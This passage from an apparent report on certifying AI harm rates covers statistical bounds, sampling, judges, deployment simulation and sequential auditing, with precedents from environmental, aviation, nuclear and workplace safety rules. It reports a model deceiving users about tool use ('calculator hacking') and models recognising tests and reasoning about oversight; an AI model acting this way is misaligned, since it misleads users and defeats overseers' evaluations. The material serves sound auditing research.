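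The size of the gap is uncertain. Kempermann and colleagues didn't check the scoring model against human experts, and used only three profiles for each level of vulnerability in each theme. Their instructions also allowed the scoring model to mark highly vulnerable users one point lower than the general rules suggested, and users with strong resources one point higher, which may explain part of the gap. A mean score of 3 also can't be converted into a harm rate. Still, if the direction of the gap is right, a debt-advice charity and a wealth manager using the same model would have different harm rates, even if the model gave their clients identical answers.

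Customers also write their own system prompts. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under eight types of system prompt. They measured separately how well each model told safe requests from unsafe ones and how willing it was to refuse in general. The system prompt mostly changed the willingness to refuse. Every model was more willing to refuse under prompts that emphasised refusing than under prompts that emphasised answering. In their statistical model, for a system with a typical ability to tell requests apart, the average shift raises refusals from about 74% to about 82% of unsafe requests, and from about 4% to about 7% of safe ones. A response that isn't a refusal may still be harmless, since the model may ask a question or offer safe help instead. The evidence on the strongest systems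 is also thin, because GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received only 28 to 30 requests in this part of the study.

The software around the model has less predictable effects. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared direct access to six models with three scaffolds, which are programs that call a model several times to complete one task. The study scored 60,112 responses on tests of bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusal. Two of the scaffolds changed the overall share of safe responses by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits a task into pieces and has the model handle each one separately, lowered it by 7.3 points. The effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 15.5 points and DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15.1, while Llama 4 and Gemini 3 Pro each gained a little under one point. On sycophancy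 alone, Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8.

Part of this is a measurement artefact. Splitting the task removed the answer options from most of the multiple-choice questions the model saw, and Gringras found that changing the question format and scoring method alone could move scores by about 5 to 20 points. But the effects went in opposite directions for different models, so an auditor can't measure a model through the API and apply a standard correction for customers who use a scaffold. The auditor has to sample those customers' deployments.

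*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) provides the evidence closest to real traffic. It analysed 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's consumer site for the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a delusion. The most common severe form occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, but severe cases were substantially more frequent in personal areas such as relationships and lifestyle. The study covered a single product and measured only the potential for harm, because the researchers usually couldn't see what users did afterwards. If the same pattern holds among business customers, a relationship-advice app would have a rate of severe cases well above the fleet's average, and a coding assistant would have one well below it.

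An auditor who knows which customers work in such areas can test them as a separate group. Under the plan above, that group needs its own 61 deployments and 61,000 interactions, and the certificate then covers 95% of the relationship-advice apps instead of 95% of all customers. Without this step, if these apps made up 4% of the fleet, all of them could exceed the 1% limit and the fleet could still meet the requirement.

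## What the sample must represent

A confidence bound and a tolerance bound both apply only to the population that the auditor sampled. Kaur argues this by supposing that all of a model's harmful responses come from one kind of request. If that kind is almost absent from the test but common in use, the test will almost certainly produce no harmful responses, however high the harm rate in use.

For example, the model in the running example might answer every request in one particular language harmfully. If 1 in 100,000 test requests is in that language, there is a 97% chance that the auditor's 3,000 trials will include no harmful answers. If a tenth of the customers' requests are in that language, the harm rate in use is 10%, a hundred times the norm.

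To apply the test result to real use, the auditor needs an assumption that links the two distributions. One option is to assume that no kind of request is more than $w$ times as common in use as in the test. If the model also treats the same request the same way in both settings, each kind contributes at most $w$ times as much harm in use, so

$$p_{\text{use}} \le w \, p_{\text{test}}.$$

If $w$ is 10, a 0.1% bound from the test supports only a 1% bound in use. Tolerance bounds weaken in the same way. If at most 5% of deployments in the sampled population are bad, and no kind of deployment is more than twice as common in the real fleet as in that population, up to 10% of the fleet could be bad. The test can't supply $w$, because its results contain no information about requests that never appear in it.

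### Benchmarks and real requests

To measure how far two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, are from ordinary use, Kaur compared their prompts with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur scored similarity by shared wording and by a neural network's representation of meaning. On both measures, benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other (0.18 and 0.19) as to the real queries (0.057 and 0.055).

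The benchmarks' designers wanted hostile prompts, while LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly reflects ordinary use, so the difference between them doesn't mean that the benchmarks are badly designed. The benchmarks may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that could be used to check. Textual similarity also doesn't measure how much the harm rates differ, so an auditor can't convert these scores into a value for $w$.

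Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 89% use a fixed dataset and 68% test only one prompt and one response at a time. They also criticise developers for presenting the failure rate observed on such a dataset as the probability of unsafe behaviour.

Their remedy is to weight each category of harm by how common it is in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, failed to refuse 2.2% of one benchmark's self-harm prompts and 4.9% of its hate prompts. In WildChat, a public dataset of ChatGPT conversations that users shared in exchange for free access, about 0.05% of requests concern self-harm and 0.14% concern hate. Multiplying the two rates for each category gives about 1 unrefused request in 100,000 for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate, so a twofold difference on the benchmark becomes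 a sixfold difference in estimated exposure.

The calculation assumes that a model refuses real self-harm requests as often as it refuses those in the benchmark. It also assumes that WildChat's users are typical. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) suggests that they may be more technically skilled than most, or more eager to hide their identity. According to that paper, the skew is difficult or impossible to measure because companies keep the vast majority of real conversations private.

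### Correlated prompts

Even prompts from the right population can provide less evidence than their number suggests. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and auditors often sample several responses to each prompt. Responses within such a family tend to succeed or fail together. Survey statisticians measure this with the intra-class correlation ρ, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between families. If each family has $m$ members, the variance of the estimated harm rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

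$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Suppose the auditor's 3,000 responses came from 300 templates with ten prompts each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1.9, so the 3,000 responses estimate the harm rate about as precisely as 1,579 independent ones would.

Kaur advises against putting 1,579 into the exact binomial bound, because that bound requires a whole number of independent trials and an effective sample size is only an approximation based on variances. Kaur recommends publishing the ordinary bound alongside one from a model that includes the correlation, such as the beta-binomial. The table shows how much the choice matters when all 3,000 responses are harmless.

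| Treatment of the 3,000 clean responses | 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- |
| Independent trials | 0.10% |
| Beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.1 | 0.14% |
| Binomial bound with 1,579 trials | 0.19% |
| 300 templates, each counted as one trial | 0.99% |

Here the shortcut is too cautious. The bound in the last row is much weaker, but it holds for any correlation as long as the templates are a random sample, because the harm rate per response can't exceed the share of templates that produce at least one harmful response. An auditor who wants to claim a harm rate below 0.99% therefore needs evidence about ρ. A clean test provides none, because there are no harms to compare between families.

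Measured correlations range widely. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, the 20 responses to each prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 responses had an effective sample size of 407. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions generated from rules, has about 45 questions per rule and a correlation of about 0.9. Its effective sample size is about 130, and confidence intervals that account for the correlation are about six times as wide as those that ignore it. Neither study measured harm, so an auditor can't use their correlations.

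Misalignment researchers have begun to count samples more strictly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and every response to them as a single unit. Counting each row separately would have inflated the effective sample size for one of its measurements more than a hundredfold.

The Claude 2 model card of 2023, which reports 4 flagged prompts out of 328, is an early example of the problem. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. A reader who mistook the four prompts for four harmful responses among the 1,640 sampled would get an upper limit of about 0.62%, a fifth of the correct limit for prompts. The card reports that in one of the four cases about half of the sampled responses were affected, which shows that responses to the same prompt were correlated but isn't enough to estimate ρ. In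 a preliminary review of nine disclosures by leading developers, Kaur found only one result with an exact count of harms and an exact number of trials, and none with the information needed to correct for correlation.

### Harms the judge misses

If the judge misses a share $f$ of harmful responses and has no false alarms, the test measures $p(1-f)$ instead of the harm rate $p$, so the auditor has to divide the bound by $1-f$.

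If the judge misses a small share of harms, the bound needs only a small correction. After 3,000 clean responses, the bound rises from 0.0998% to 0.103% if the judge misses 3% of harms, and to 0.105% if it misses 5%. Both are just above the norm of 0.1%, so the auditor would have to refuse the certificate. The auditor would need 3,087 clean responses instead of 2,995 to make up for a 3% miss rate, and 3,152 to make up for 5%.

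Not knowing the judge's miss rate has a larger effect on the bound. If the judge catches 97 of 100 responses known to be harmful, its true miss rate could plausibly be well above 3%. If the auditor splits the 5% risk of error equally between the judge's test and the model's, the judge's miss rate could be as high as 8.5%, and the bound on the model's harm rate rises to 0.134%. The 100 examples also have to resemble the harms that occur in use, because a judge that catches obvious instructions for a crime may miss subtle encouragement of self-harm.

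Asking the same automated judge several times helps little, because a judge that misses a harm once is likely to miss it again. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated each item ten times. On one benchmark, the ratings were so strongly correlated that ten gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses would flag about 30 in a test of 3,000 harmless responses, and the model would fail. Human reviewers can correct these false alarms by checking every flagged response, but they won't see the harms the judge missed. To estimate how many it missed, the auditor also needs a random sample of unflagged responses. Harms are so rare among these that the sample may have to be nearly as large as the original test.

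### Testing on real conversations

A developer can avoid much of the guesswork about prompts by testing a new model on conversations that people had with the previous one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They sampled user messages uniformly from recent ChatGPT traffic, kept each conversation up to that message, and had the candidate model write the next reply. An automated grader then checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or deceiving the user about tool use. After release, they graded real traffic the same way and compared the rates. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, deployed between August 2025 and March 2026.

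The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates in actual use. For prohibited content whose rate changed by at least half between versions, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's set of prompts chosen because they had caused failures before.

But the simulation had no clear advantage over assuming that the new model would behave like the old one. It gave the better forecast for GPT-5.4 in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. The simulation did beat the selected prompts on average, with a p-value of 0.047, but Williams and colleagues don't treat this result as confirmatory because they had corrected errors in the data after seeing the outcomes.

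The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate in real use was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A confidence bound wouldn't have warned the developer, because it allows only for sampling error and not for a difference between the simulation and real use. Two cases in 100,000 simulated replies, for instance, give a 95% upper bound of 6.3 per 100,000.

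Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to their simulated environment. When they reran GPT-5.4 on its own recent conversations, it still behaved differently than it had in the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Tools make such a copy difficult because a reply may depend on the state of a website or code repository at the time. In a separate experiment with coding agents, they had another model imitate the tools' responses, giving it the original conversation, the matching version of the code and other records. When a model was shown a real and a simulated continuation and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

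An auditor could allow for forecast error with a safety margin, as Yu and colleagues suggest by analogy with engineering. To certify a norm of 1 in 1,000 with a fivefold margin, the auditor would test for 1 in 5,000, which takes 14,978 clean trials. A margin large enough to cover the calculator error would take about 63,000 clean trials. Auditors can use past forecasts to choose a margin, but they can't be sure it will cover the next model's error.

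The study also left out API and ChatGPT Enterprise traffic, so its results can't be applied directly to the business customers in the running example. Outside auditors also lack the conversations, which only the developer has. When Williams and colleagues started from WildChat instead of recent traffic, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, and the simulation was right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would do better. That is accurate enough to suggest where to look for problems, but a regulator would need access to the developer's own records to bound the harm rate.

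### Modelling the operating conditions

When no record of use exists, the auditor can model how the system will be used. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) proposes a way to do this for systems such as trains that detect obstacles on the track. The mix of test cases matters because it changes the measured accuracy. If a classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, a tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. With Germany's ratio of about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%.

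Wiesbrock starts from an ontology, a structured list of everything that can occur in the system's environment. For a train, this includes the type of line, the curves, the signals, the weather and the people or vehicles nearby. The modeller then states how common each option is and how the options depend on each other, for example that high-speed lines have few tight curves. An algorithm computes a probability for every combination of options from these statements, and the tester draws test cases according to those probabilities.

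Wiesbrock also gives a formula for the number of test cases. For a norm of 0.1% and a system at half that rate, it gives about 20,000 cases for a 5% chance of false approval and a 20% chance of false refusal. This is close to the 19,439-trial plan with 12 permitted failures. Wiesbrock uses α for the chance of false refusal, so readers should check which error is which.

If a developer already has test results, the tester can sort the cases into the model's classes and weight each class by its modelled frequency. In the example, either tester could have recovered the 90.7% this way. Weighting can't help with a class that has no test cases, and a result that depends on a few heavily weighted cases is less certain than you would expect from the total number of cases.

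The same model can support separate requirements for subgroups. Wiesbrock imagines a system that may miss a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. It misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million. If the groups are equally common, the average miss rate is about at the limit, although people with dark skin face 200 times the risk. To test each group separately, the tester can fix the skin colour, draw the other conditions from the model, and require each group to meet the limit.

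The certificate depends on the frequencies the modeller assigns to the classes, and more tests can't correct them if they are wrong. Wiesbrock would refine the classes until every case in a class has about the same chance of failure, but concedes that this can hardly be done systematically. It would be harder still for a language model, because people can ask it about anything. The method is more promising for a model with a narrow job, such as answering questions about bank accounts, where the company deploying it can list the likely requests and check the frequencies against its own records.

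### How long a certificate lasts

A representative sample still describes only one model during one period. In OpenAI's production traffic, the rate of hateful content per 100,000 replies was 11.4 for GPT-5, 38.0 for GPT-5.1, 17.8 for GPT-5.2 and 39.0 for GPT-5.4. The rate of extremist content rose about eighteenfold from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, though from a very low base. A regulator needs to know which rates have changed in a new version and can't learn this from the old certificate. This remains a problem even though the previous rate was a good forecast for many other kinds of misbehaviour, which a developer might argue is a reason to carry the certificate over.

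Harm rates also change while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues found that for a typical category the rate varied more within one deployment than between successive models. They can't say how much of this variation came from users, because OpenAI also updated system prompts during the same periods. Either cause is a reason for a certificate to name the system prompt and the period of use as well as the model, and to expire when any of them changes substantially.

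A test sample may also misrepresent real use if the model can tell that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test. It correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests, and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. In alignment tests, 62% to 76% of the records contained reasoning about how the model was being overseen or graded, compared with 0.12% in real use. In simulated deployments, the rates of such reasoning were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

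A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave better in it. But if a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, a longer test doesn't help, because the model will pass 3 million trials as easily as 3,000. Simulated deployments reduce this risk because they use real prompts. Even so, no amount of data from before deployment can bound the harm from behaviour that changes after approval.

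### Checking continuously

A regulator can respond by having the auditor keep sampling after approval. The ordinary bounds don't suit this because their error rates hold only for a sample size fixed in advance. Suppose the auditor runs the zero-failure test of 2,995 trials and, if the model doesn't pass, extends the test to 4,742 trials with one failure permitted. Each plan alone would pass a model whose harm rate equals the norm 5% of the time, but together they pass it about 7.6% of the time. An auditor who can keep checking indefinitely and stop at the first favourable result is certain to reach a false conclusion eventually.

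*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that allows unlimited checks. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against a hypothesis after every observation. The odds are set so that nobody can expect to profit if the hypothesis is true, and the chance that the money ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most α. With α at 5%, the auditor can reject the hypothesis as soon as the money has grown twentyfold, no matter how often they check or why they stop.

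In the running example, the auditor could bet against the hypothesis that the harm rate is still at or below 0.1%, using 0.2% as the alternative. The money doubles with every harmful response and shrinks by about 0.1% with every harmless one. If the harm rate rose to 0.5%, the money would reach 20 times its starting amount after roughly 1,300 responses on average. If the rate stayed at or below 0.1%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm would be at most 5%.

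The auditor can also use the method to approve a model, by betting against the hypothesis that its rate is above the norm. With 0.05% as the alternative, the money reaches 20 after 5,987 harmless responses, twice as many as the zero-failure test requires. But a harmful response halves the money, and about 1,385 more harmless ones restore it, so a good model can still be approved after an early failure, and the auditor doesn't have to fix the number of permitted failures in advance.

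These calculations still require responses drawn at random from actual use. Zhou and colleagues study auditors who instead look for weaknesses, choosing each test in light of earlier results. Such a search can't measure the average harm rate, because it deliberately concentrates on bad cases. It can test whether the system has a "failure mode", which they define as a group of inputs that makes up at least a set share of all inputs and on which average performance falls below a set minimum.

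Suppose a regulator sets the thresholds for a failure mode at 5% of deployments and an average harm rate of 1%. Ruling out such failure modes is stricter than the earlier requirement that at most 5% of deployments exceed 1%, because the average also reflects how far the worst deployments exceed the limit. In the concentrated fleet, 80 of the 4,000 deployments have a harm rate of 5% and the others 0.05%. Only 2% of deployments exceed 1%, so the fleet meets the earlier requirement. But the worst 200 deployments, which make up 5% of the fleet, have an average harm rate of 2.03%, so they form a failure mode.

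An auditor who knows which group to test can gather evidence against a system quickly. If the auditor suspects that a group's harm rate is 10% and bets on that figure against a limit of 1%, two harmful responses in the first 18 are enough to reject the claim that the group meets the limit. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, which used science questions and much higher error rates, an auditor who knew which group was weak needed about 15 to 25 observations.

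Passing the audit is harder to interpret. The auditor has to set a budget, which is the number of observations within which they expect to find a failure mode if one exists. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully show that the search has failed before the budget runs out. After that, the auditor bets against the hypothesis that the groups they are now choosing are below the acceptable level. If the bet succeeds, the system has passed this auditor's search, but it may still have a failure mode that a better auditor would have found. Zhou and colleagues' proof that a pass shows the whole system to be robust applies only in the limit of a large budget, and only to an auditor who is certain to eventually find a failure mode if one exists.

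The experiments show how much this depends on the auditor. In the simulations, auditors with a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that had a real failure mode. Zhou and colleagues also audited a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An auditor that learned from earlier results concentrated on the weak categories and detected the failure more often than auditors with fixed plans. A regulator who accepts a pass as evidence of safety therefore has to examine the auditor too, for example by checking how often the auditor finds weaknesses planted in a test system.

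## How other safety rules choose

Regulators of groundwater, aircraft, nuclear reactors and workplaces have long had to choose between bounding an average and bounding a share. They usually document their reasons, which makes their choices useful precedents for AI.

### Groundwater and a fixed standard

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued guidance in 2009 for sites that store or bury hazardous waste. Operators regularly sample groundwater from wells at these sites. If a chemical's concentration rises above its background level, which is the level without a leak from the site, the operator compares the concentration with a groundwater protection standard, often the legal limit for drinking water. If the concentration exceeds the standard, the operator has to clean up the water.

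EPA recommends confidence intervals for comparing a well with a fixed standard, but the regulator first has to decide what the standard represents. The drinking-water limit for a carcinogen typically assumes that someone drinks two litres a day for 70 years at the average concentration. High and low concentrations offset each other because the same person drinks all the water, so the operator should bound the mean.

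Even a short exposure to nitrate above 10 milligrams per litre can deprive an infant of oxygen, and cleaner water the next month doesn't undo the damage. EPA therefore treats the nitrate limit as a limit on an upper percentile. A limit on the 90th percentile, for example, allows at most 10% of exposures to exceed it. EPA calls the resulting test a confidence interval around a percentile, and the upper end of that interval is a tolerance bound.

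Testing the wrong quantity can reverse a compliance decision. EPA's *Compliance/Assessment and Corrective Action Tests* (2009) gives eight benzene measurements from a landfill under clean-up, where the limit is 5 parts per billion (ppb). Seven are at or below 1.8 ppb and one is 16.1. If the logarithms of the measurements follow a normal distribution, the 95% upper bound is 2.8 ppb for the median but 18.7 ppb for the mean. So the operator has shown that the median meets the limit, but not that the mean does.

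EPA programmes interpret drinking-water limits differently. The Superfund clean-up programme usually compares a mean with the limit, while small water systems that take one or two samples a year compare each sample with it. The EPA guidance leaves the choice to state and regional authorities and recommends that they apply one definition throughout a programme. For those that choose a percentile, it suggests a content of 80% to 95% with 90% to 95% confidence.

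### Reversing the burden of proof

EPA changes what the operator or regulator has to prove once someone has confirmed contamination. If $\theta$ is the mean or percentile being tested and $G$ is the standard, the two tests are:

| Stage | Presumption | Evidence that overturns it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring for a violation | $\theta \le G$ | The lower confidence limit is above $G$ |
| Showing that a clean-up worked | $\theta \ge G$ | The upper confidence limit is below $G$ |

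EPA reasons that a regulator should have positive evidence of a violation before requiring a clean-up, because clean-ups are expensive and difficult. After the regulator requires one, the greater danger is that the operator stops while the water is still polluted.

The same data can fail both tests. In one of EPA's examples, a permit says that the pesticide aldicarb may exceed 30 ppb at most 5% of the time, so the regulator has to test the 95th percentile. Four monthly samples from one well contain 19.9, 29.6, 18.7 and 24.2 ppb. Their mean is 23.10 and their standard deviation is 4.93. Using the factors for a normal distribution, the 99% confidence limits on the 95th percentile are

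$$\text{lower} = 23.10 + 0.443 \times 4.93 = 25.28,$$

$$\text{upper} = 23.10 + 9.083 \times 4.93 = 67.88.$$

The standard of 30 ppb lies between the lower and upper limits, so the regulator couldn't declare a violation during routine monitoring, and the operator couldn't declare success at the end of a clean-up, even though every sample was below 30 ppb. The interval is so wide because four samples provide little information about a 95th percentile. Another well in the example has readings between 2.3 and 6.9 ppb and an upper limit of 23.59 ppb, so it would pass even the clean-up test.

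The reversal also changes what α means. During monitoring, α is the chance of wrongly declaring a violation, and during a clean-up it is the chance of declaring polluted water clean. EPA therefore sets α differently in the two stages. For monitoring, it advises regulators to decide first how likely the test should be to detect a real violation, then accept the resulting false-alarm rate. For clean-ups, it recommends an α of 5% or 10%. The operator bears the risk of continuing a clean-up that has already worked, but can reduce that risk by taking more samples.

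If a test is inconclusive, EPA lets the operator keep sampling and recompute the limit after every one or two new measurements. This makes better use of scarce data than starting again, but each new calculation adds another chance of error. The same problem arises when an auditor extends a failed zero-failure test. EPA acknowledges that the successive tests aren't independent.

### When background levels replace the standard

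Some chemicals have no health-based standard, and arsenic and selenium sometimes exceed their standards even in uncontaminated water. In these cases the regulator has to compare the wells with background levels, and EPA recommends using a prediction limit or a tolerance limit.

The operator calculates a prediction limit from background samples, and the next few readings, or their average, should stay below it. A site that checks ten chemicals in 30 wells twice a year makes 600 comparisons. If each had a 1% chance of a false alarm and they were independent, the site would have a 99.8% chance of at least one false alarm a year. EPA aims to keep that chance to about 10%. EPA's *Detection Monitoring Tests* (2009) therefore combines prediction limits with retesting, so that one high reading isn't conclusive.

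With a tolerance limit, the operator calculates a bound with 95% content and 95% confidence from the background samples and uses it as the standard. The operator then compares a confidence limit on each well's mean with that standard. EPA sets the standard this high because one equal to the background average would cause many false alarms. It would also make a successful clean-up almost impossible to prove, since even water restored to its background level would have a mean equal to the standard, not below it.

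When an upper tolerance bound on background samples becomes the standard, having less data makes the standard more lenient. EPA simulates arsenic levels with a mean of 40 micrograms per litre and a standard deviation of 16, so the true 95th percentile is about 66. If eight background samples had exactly that mean and standard deviation, the tolerance bound would be 91. With 20 such samples, it would be 78. By contrast, having less data makes the test stricter when an auditor compares an upper tolerance bound with a fixed limit. EPA recommends at least eight to ten background samples, and warns that a standard set above background may conflict with state policies against letting water quality decline.

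### Aircraft materials

Pieces of the same material vary in strength, so aircraft designers need a value that nearly all of them will reach. The US rule for large aeroplanes, *Material strength properties and material design values* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires a lower tolerance bound. Where the load passes through a single member whose failure would destroy the component's structural integrity, the material must reach the design value with 99% probability and 95% confidence. Where other members could safely take over the load, the required probability is 90%, also with 95% confidence. Engineers call these A-basis and B-basis values, although the rule doesn't use those names.

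Suppose ten specimens of an alloy have a mean strength of 500 megapascals and a standard deviation of 20, and that strength is normally distributed. The A-basis value is then 500 − 3.981 × 20, or about 420 megapascals, and the B-basis value is 500 − 2.355 × 20, or about 453. Without the normal assumption, Wilks's formula would set the A-basis value at the strength of the weakest of 299 specimens and the B-basis value at the strength of the weakest of 29.

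An average would be unsuitable because a strong part in one aircraft can't carry the load for a weak part in another. For a more serious failure, the rule raises the content and leaves the confidence at 95%, which reduces the share of material that may be too weak but not the chance that the test was misleading. A piece below the design value breaks only if the load is high enough.

A manufacturer can use higher design values if it tests a specimen of each item before use and shows that the item is strong enough. The manufacturer then relies on evidence about each item rather than a claim about most items.

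The federal rule for smaller helicopters, in the eCFR's *Material strength properties and design values*, has the same 99% and 95% requirement for single load paths. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's rule for gliders, also titled *Material strength properties and design values*, instead requires the probability of an understrength structure to be "extremely remote". It gives no percentages and refers readers to separate guidance, so a manufacturer couldn't work out a sample size from the rule alone.

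### Nuclear safety analysis

Nuclear regulators apply a tolerance bound to the results of accident calculations. The US rule on emergency cooling (10 CFR 50.46) limits the temperature of the fuel's metal cladding to 2,200°F. When an operator uses realistic calculations, the rule requires a high probability that the result stays within the limit once uncertainty is included, but it doesn't define "high". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1989 guidance accepts 95%, mainly for consistency with existing engineering practice. Analysts commonly add 95% confidence, which leads to the 59-run method that Pál and Makai criticised as unrepeatable.

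The average temperature across the runs would be little use to the regulator, because cool runs don't make the fuel any safer in the runs that exceed the limit. The population is the set of possible calculations for one reactor under varying assumptions, so the 95% doesn't mean that 5% of reactors may overheat.

### Workplace exposure

Most workplace limits for dust and chemicals apply to a worker's average exposure over an eight-hour shift. Employers can't prove that no shift will ever exceed such a limit. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) publishes the standard for testing compliance, EN 689 *Workplace exposure* (2018), which explains that certainty would require measuring every worker on every working day. This is possible for ionising radiation but impractical for many chemicals.

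The standard's statistical test therefore uses an upper tolerance limit with 95% content and 70% confidence. Guidance from the British Occupational Hygiene Society (BOHS) and its Dutch counterpart uses the same two figures for groups of workers with similar exposure. BOHS's *Testing Compliance with Occupational Exposure Limits for Airborne Substances* (2022) gives two objections to treating a limit as absolute. An employer could never prove compliance, and an employer with a few good results would have an incentive to stop measuring before a bad result appeared. A reasonable number of measurements can support a claim about the 95th percentile.

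BOHS uses a confidence level of only 70% because employers can afford few measurements, and it considers that level a reasonable balance between failing workplaces that comply and passing ones that don't. In its example from a cotton mill, 26 measurements give an estimated mean of 0.62 milligrams per cubic metre and a 95% upper confidence limit of 1.98 on the 95th percentile. Seven of those measurements, chosen at random, give almost the same mean, 0.63, but an upper limit of 6.9.

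Requiring only 70% confidence makes false approval much more likely. A group exactly at the boundary, with 5% of exposures above the limit, can pass up to 30% of the time. At 95% confidence this would fall to 5%, but the test would be much harder to pass. Suppose an employer takes nine measurements with a geometric standard deviation of two. For the group to pass, its typical exposure has to be below about 24% of the limit at 70% confidence, and below about 12% at 95% confidence.

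Even requiring 70% confidence is stricter than using a best estimate. In *Is the New EN689 a Better Standard to Test Compliance*, D'Errico, Houba and Kromhout (2021) applied the 1995 and 2018 versions of the European standard to 1,383 dust measurements from 210 groups of workers. Under the old version, which they simplified for the comparison, a group passed if the estimated share of exposures above the limit was no more than 5%. Of the groups, 17% failed this test and 29% failed the new one, which uses a tolerance limit. The study can't establish how many of the additional failures were mistakes, because the groups' true exposures are unknown.

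A group test can also hide differences between workers. Suppose three people in a crew of ten exceed the limit on 15% of their shifts and the other seven never do. Only 4.5% of all shifts exceed the limit, so the crew meets the group requirement. But the law protects each worker, and BOHS points out that an employer may not offset one person's high exposure with another's low exposure.

BOHS therefore adds a second test when differences between workers account for at least a fifth of the total variance. The estimated share of workers who exceed the limit on more than 5% of their shifts must be below 20%. The crew in the example would fail because its share is 30%. Shifts are grouped within workers just as interactions are grouped within deployments. BOHS allows a share above zero because the test fits a smooth curve to the measurements, and the curve always places some workers above any limit.

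### What decides the choice

| Rule | Quantity | Share covered | Confidence | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groundwater clean-up, long-term harm | Mean concentration in a well | None stated | 90–95% | Harm builds up over a lifetime |
| Groundwater, no usable health standard | Background concentrations | 95% | 95% | The bound has to serve as the standard |
| Aircraft, single load path | Strength of the material | 99% | 95% | No other member can take the load |
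| Aircraft, redundant structure | Strength of the material | 90% | 95% | Other members can take the load |
| Nuclear accident analysis | Calculated results, such as cladding temperature | 95% | 95% | Each result has to stay within a safety limit |
| Workplace air, group test | Exposures over a shift | 95% | 70% | Nobody can measure every shift |

An average makes sense when high and low values offset each other for the person at risk, as with a carcinogen in drinking water. When each part, shift or accident can cause harm on its own, the rules use a high or low percentile. A business that uses an AI model also needs a percentile, because low harm rates in other deployments don't protect its customers. A regulator concerned with the total number of harmful responses needs the average.

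The wording of a limit can determine which statistic is tested, even when another would better reflect how the harm occurs. BOHS accepts that a worker's long-term mean exposure would be a more logical measure of health risk for substances whose effects accumulate over years, but it tests the 95th percentile because nearly all workplace limits apply to a single shift or a 15-minute period. An AI regulator that writes "no deployment may exceed 1 in 1,000" would similarly commit its auditors to checking individual deployments, even if it cared mainly about total harm.

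If there is a public standard, the operator compares a bound with it. Otherwise, a tolerance bound can serve as the standard, as it does for background groundwater and alloy strength. A regulator could set a norm for AI in the same way, from the harm rates of existing models. But the regulator would be assuming that those models are acceptable, and a small or highly variable group would produce a lenient norm, as in EPA's arsenic example.

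### Where the comparison with AI fails

These rules depend on populations that stay much the same between testing and use. EPA's basic tests require a stable mean and variance, and samples taken far enough apart to be independent, which at many sites means sampling no more than once a quarter. If contamination suddenly increases, EPA advises using only the readings since the change. If it rises or falls steadily, the operator has to fit a trend instead. The aircraft rule similarly bases its design values on material that meets approved specifications.

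AI systems change much more often. If an auditor followed EPA's advice and used only data collected since the last substantial change, they could have to restart the 2,995-trial test for every new model or system prompt.

AI auditors also can't rely on samples as small as those in these rules. Four readings from a well or nine from a workplace can give a useful bound because each reading is a measurement on a continuous scale, and the analyst assumes a distribution that often fits such data. An AI response may be scored only as harmful or harmless, so an auditor needs many responses to measure the harm rate of even one deployment.

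AI systems also face attackers who search for prompts that make a model produce harmful output, then share the ones that work. The requests a system receives can therefore become more dangerous after certification, even if the developer and its customers change nothing.

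## What AI certification rules and proposals ask for

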